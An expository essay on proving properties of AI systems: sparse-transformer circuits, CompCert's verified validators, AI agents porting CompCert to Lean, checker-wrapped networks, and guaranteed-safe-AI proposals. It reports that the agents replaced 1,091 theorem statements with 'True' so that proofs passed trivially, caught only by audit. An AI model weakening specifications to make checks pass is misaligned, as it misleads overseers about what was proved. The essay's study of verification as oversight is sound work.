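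seL4's designers made the kernel easier to verify by limiting how its parts could interact. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did something similar at OpenAI by training language models in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Researchers can also train directly for tighter bounds, as Ladner and Althoff did with an autoencoder, but the aim here is a structure that people can read.

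The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, freezing each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predict code equally well.

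The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. The average falls as the text gets longer, so it is an unreliable measure of how many brackets there are. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would make the model err, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The claim that this model always closes nested lists correctly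 is therefore false, and any proof of correct closing would need to limit the length of the list.

Sparse weights should make worst-case bounds tighter. In the earlier example of how errors compound, which multiplied three matrices, the worst case was 64 times the typical size. If each row of those matrices had only two nonzero entries, each entry of the product would be a sum of at most four terms, and the worst case would be twice the typical size.

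But Gao and colleagues did not prove any such bounds. Their evidence is that a model still does a task when everything but the circuit is removed, and does it badly when only the circuit is removed. They acknowledge that this kind of ablation is an imperfect test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also gives experimental evidence, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

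The circuit for quotation marks looks like a good place to attempt a proof, but the proof would have to cover more than nine connections. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a verifier would also need to bound the effect of the other 32. The bracket circuit's components have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

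The bigger problem is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. By comparison, designing seL4 for proof slowed it only slightly in ordinary use.

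One possible way around this is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. The results are preliminary. Because the translation is approximate, a theorem about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if someone could bound the translation error, a difficulty transcoders share.

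### How CompCert checks code it doesn't trust

CompCert shows how to get a guarantee from a component that nobody has verified. Assigning variables to registers is a difficult search problem, and the best methods are complicated. CompCert lets unproved code propose an assignment, then runs a proved checker on the result. Leroy calls such a checker a verified validator, and its theorem is

$$\text{for all } S \text{ and } C: \qquad \text{Validate}(S, C) = \text{true} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C \text{ preserves the behaviour of } S.$$

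If the validator returns false, the compiler reports an error. The combination is a verified compiler, however bad the unproved code is.

In CompCert's original design, the validator checked only the register assignment. It confirmed that variables needed at the same time have different registers, that each variable has the right kind of register for its type, and that the compiler may use every assigned location. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extended validation to the whole translation, including cases where a variable has to move to memory because the registers are full.

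Their validator works backwards through the code and keeps a list of equations that must hold for the two programs to give the same result. The table shows how it works on the four-line program whose registers CompCert assigned earlier.

| Original line | Compiled line | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 4: return c | return R1 | c = R1 |
| 3: c := b + x | R1 := R1 + R2 | b = R1, x = R2 |
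| 2: b := a * 2 | R1 := R1 * 2 | a = R1, x = R2 |
| 1: a := x + 1 | R1 := R2 + 1 | x = R2 |

The only condition left at the start is that $x$ is in R2, where the compiled program receives it, so the validator accepts the translation.

Suppose the unproved code mistakenly puts $a$ in R2 as well. The compiled program's first line becomes R2 := R2 + 1, and its second becomes R1 := R2 * 2. Line 3 still requires $x$ = R2, but line 1 has overwritten R2 without changing $x$. The validator can't guarantee this equation, so it rejects the translation.

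The validator is 350 lines long, and its proof takes 900 lines. Fully verifying CompCert's original passes for the same job took more than 10,000 lines of proof. Validation adds about 6% to compilation time. On CompCert's test programs it raised no false alarms, and it caught several mistakes in a new method for moving variables to memory.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that compilation will succeed. If three variables all conflict with one another and there are only two registers, no assignment of all three to registers can pass. In return, people can try new methods without proving anything about them. An intern at Gallium, a French research group, replaced the register allocator with one based on a general-purpose optimisation solver and checked its output with an updated version of the same validator. With the new allocator, CompCert took about five minutes to compile a set of programs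 that normally took two seconds. According to *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023), several later improvements to CompCert also use proved checkers.

### When the untrusted author is an AI

Proof assistants handle AI-written proofs the same way, with the kernel as the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule is that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". Claude wrote one of Lean's additional kernels, which departs from this rule, although that kernel has its own proof.

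In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work an AI can do. One expert directed a team of AI agents that moved the core of CompCert, about 149,000 lines of Rocq, to Lean in six weeks. The agents proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list. The expert intervened 1,071 times but gave technical direction only three times.

The project also shows that a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which Lean accepted because "True" is a valid statement and easy to prove. Lean's checks made it safe to ignore how the agents found their proofs, but the researchers still had to check the theorem statements. They used independent agents to compare these with the Rocq originals over 11 rounds of review, before most of the proofs existed.

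Wang and colleagues then had the AI model GPT-6 Astra improve the compiler for 24 hours. Programs compiled with the new Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, and the correctness theorem still held. The same model's work on the Rocq version cut running time by 2.3%. The model made only one attempt with each version, so this is weak evidence that Lean suits AI better, but it shows that an unverified author can change verified software safely.

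The same scheme could apply to a network's answers. If $N$ is the network, the deployed system would be

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} N(x) & \text{if Check}(x, N(x)) = \text{true} \\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the checker would confirm that the answer is at least as large as each number and equal to one of them. The system would then never give a wrong answer, and it would refuse to answer on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. This is a much stronger guarantee than the cubic proof's 95.3%, and it doesn't require interpreting the weights.

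For this task, though, the guarantee isn't worth having, because the check needs up to eight comparisons and the loop finds the answer with three. A checker is useful when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with register assignments and mathematical proofs. Refusing to answer must also be safe. A compiler can stop with an error message, but a car on the road has to keep steering, so it would need a second, verified controller to take over.

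### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general version of this approach for AI systems that act in the world. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

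The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or in some cases an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. The AI can remain a black box.

The car controller from Daggitt and colleagues fits this description. The world model consists of the rules for the car's position and velocity and the limits on wind and sensor errors. The specification is that the car stays on the road, and the verifier is a solver and a proof assistant used together.

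A world model is necessary because harm depends on what happens after the system produces an output. It also adds a new source of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proof of safety over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

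People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible behaviour for each person and requiring the system to be safe for all of it, much as the car's proof allows for any permitted wind. As with other worst-case bounds, the drawback is that few useful actions will be provably safe if the range is wide enough to include everything people might do.

They reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. At most, this shows that an AI could have such a model, not that people could obtain one they could check.

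The specification is at least as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network, which brings back the problem of interpretation. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider replacing vague terms with measurable proxies, or using a trained network inside the specification to decide when a term applies, though the theorem would then be only as good as that network's decisions.

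### What could one claim about the deployed system?

| What people deploy | What they could claim | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| An extracted program, without the network | It meets its specification on every input | A program that does the task well enough to replace the network |
| The network, with an extracted program as its explanation | Nothing from the program's proof alone | A proof that the network matches the program |
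| A weight-sparse network | Possibly tighter bounds than for a dense network | Someone to prove the bounds, and a sparse network that is capable enough |
| Any network with a proved checker | Every answer that passes meets the specification | A specification that a program can check, and a safe way to refuse |
| A system with a world model and a verifier | It is safe, or harm is unlikely, according to the world model | An accurate world model and an adequate definition of harm |

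When a task has a checkable specification, the checker gives the strongest guarantee for the least work. The guarantee still holds after retraining because the theorem doesn't depend on the network's weights. But it doesn't cover how often the network will produce an acceptable answer. If the network always failed the check, the system would be safe but useless, like Leroy's example of a compiler that rejects every program.

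Extraction and sparse training could in principle provide that information, because they make the algorithm easier to examine. So far, they have worked on much smaller systems than the ones people most want guarantees about. When a large language model writes a program and a proof, a proof assistant can already check both, but no comparable program can check whether the model's advice is good.
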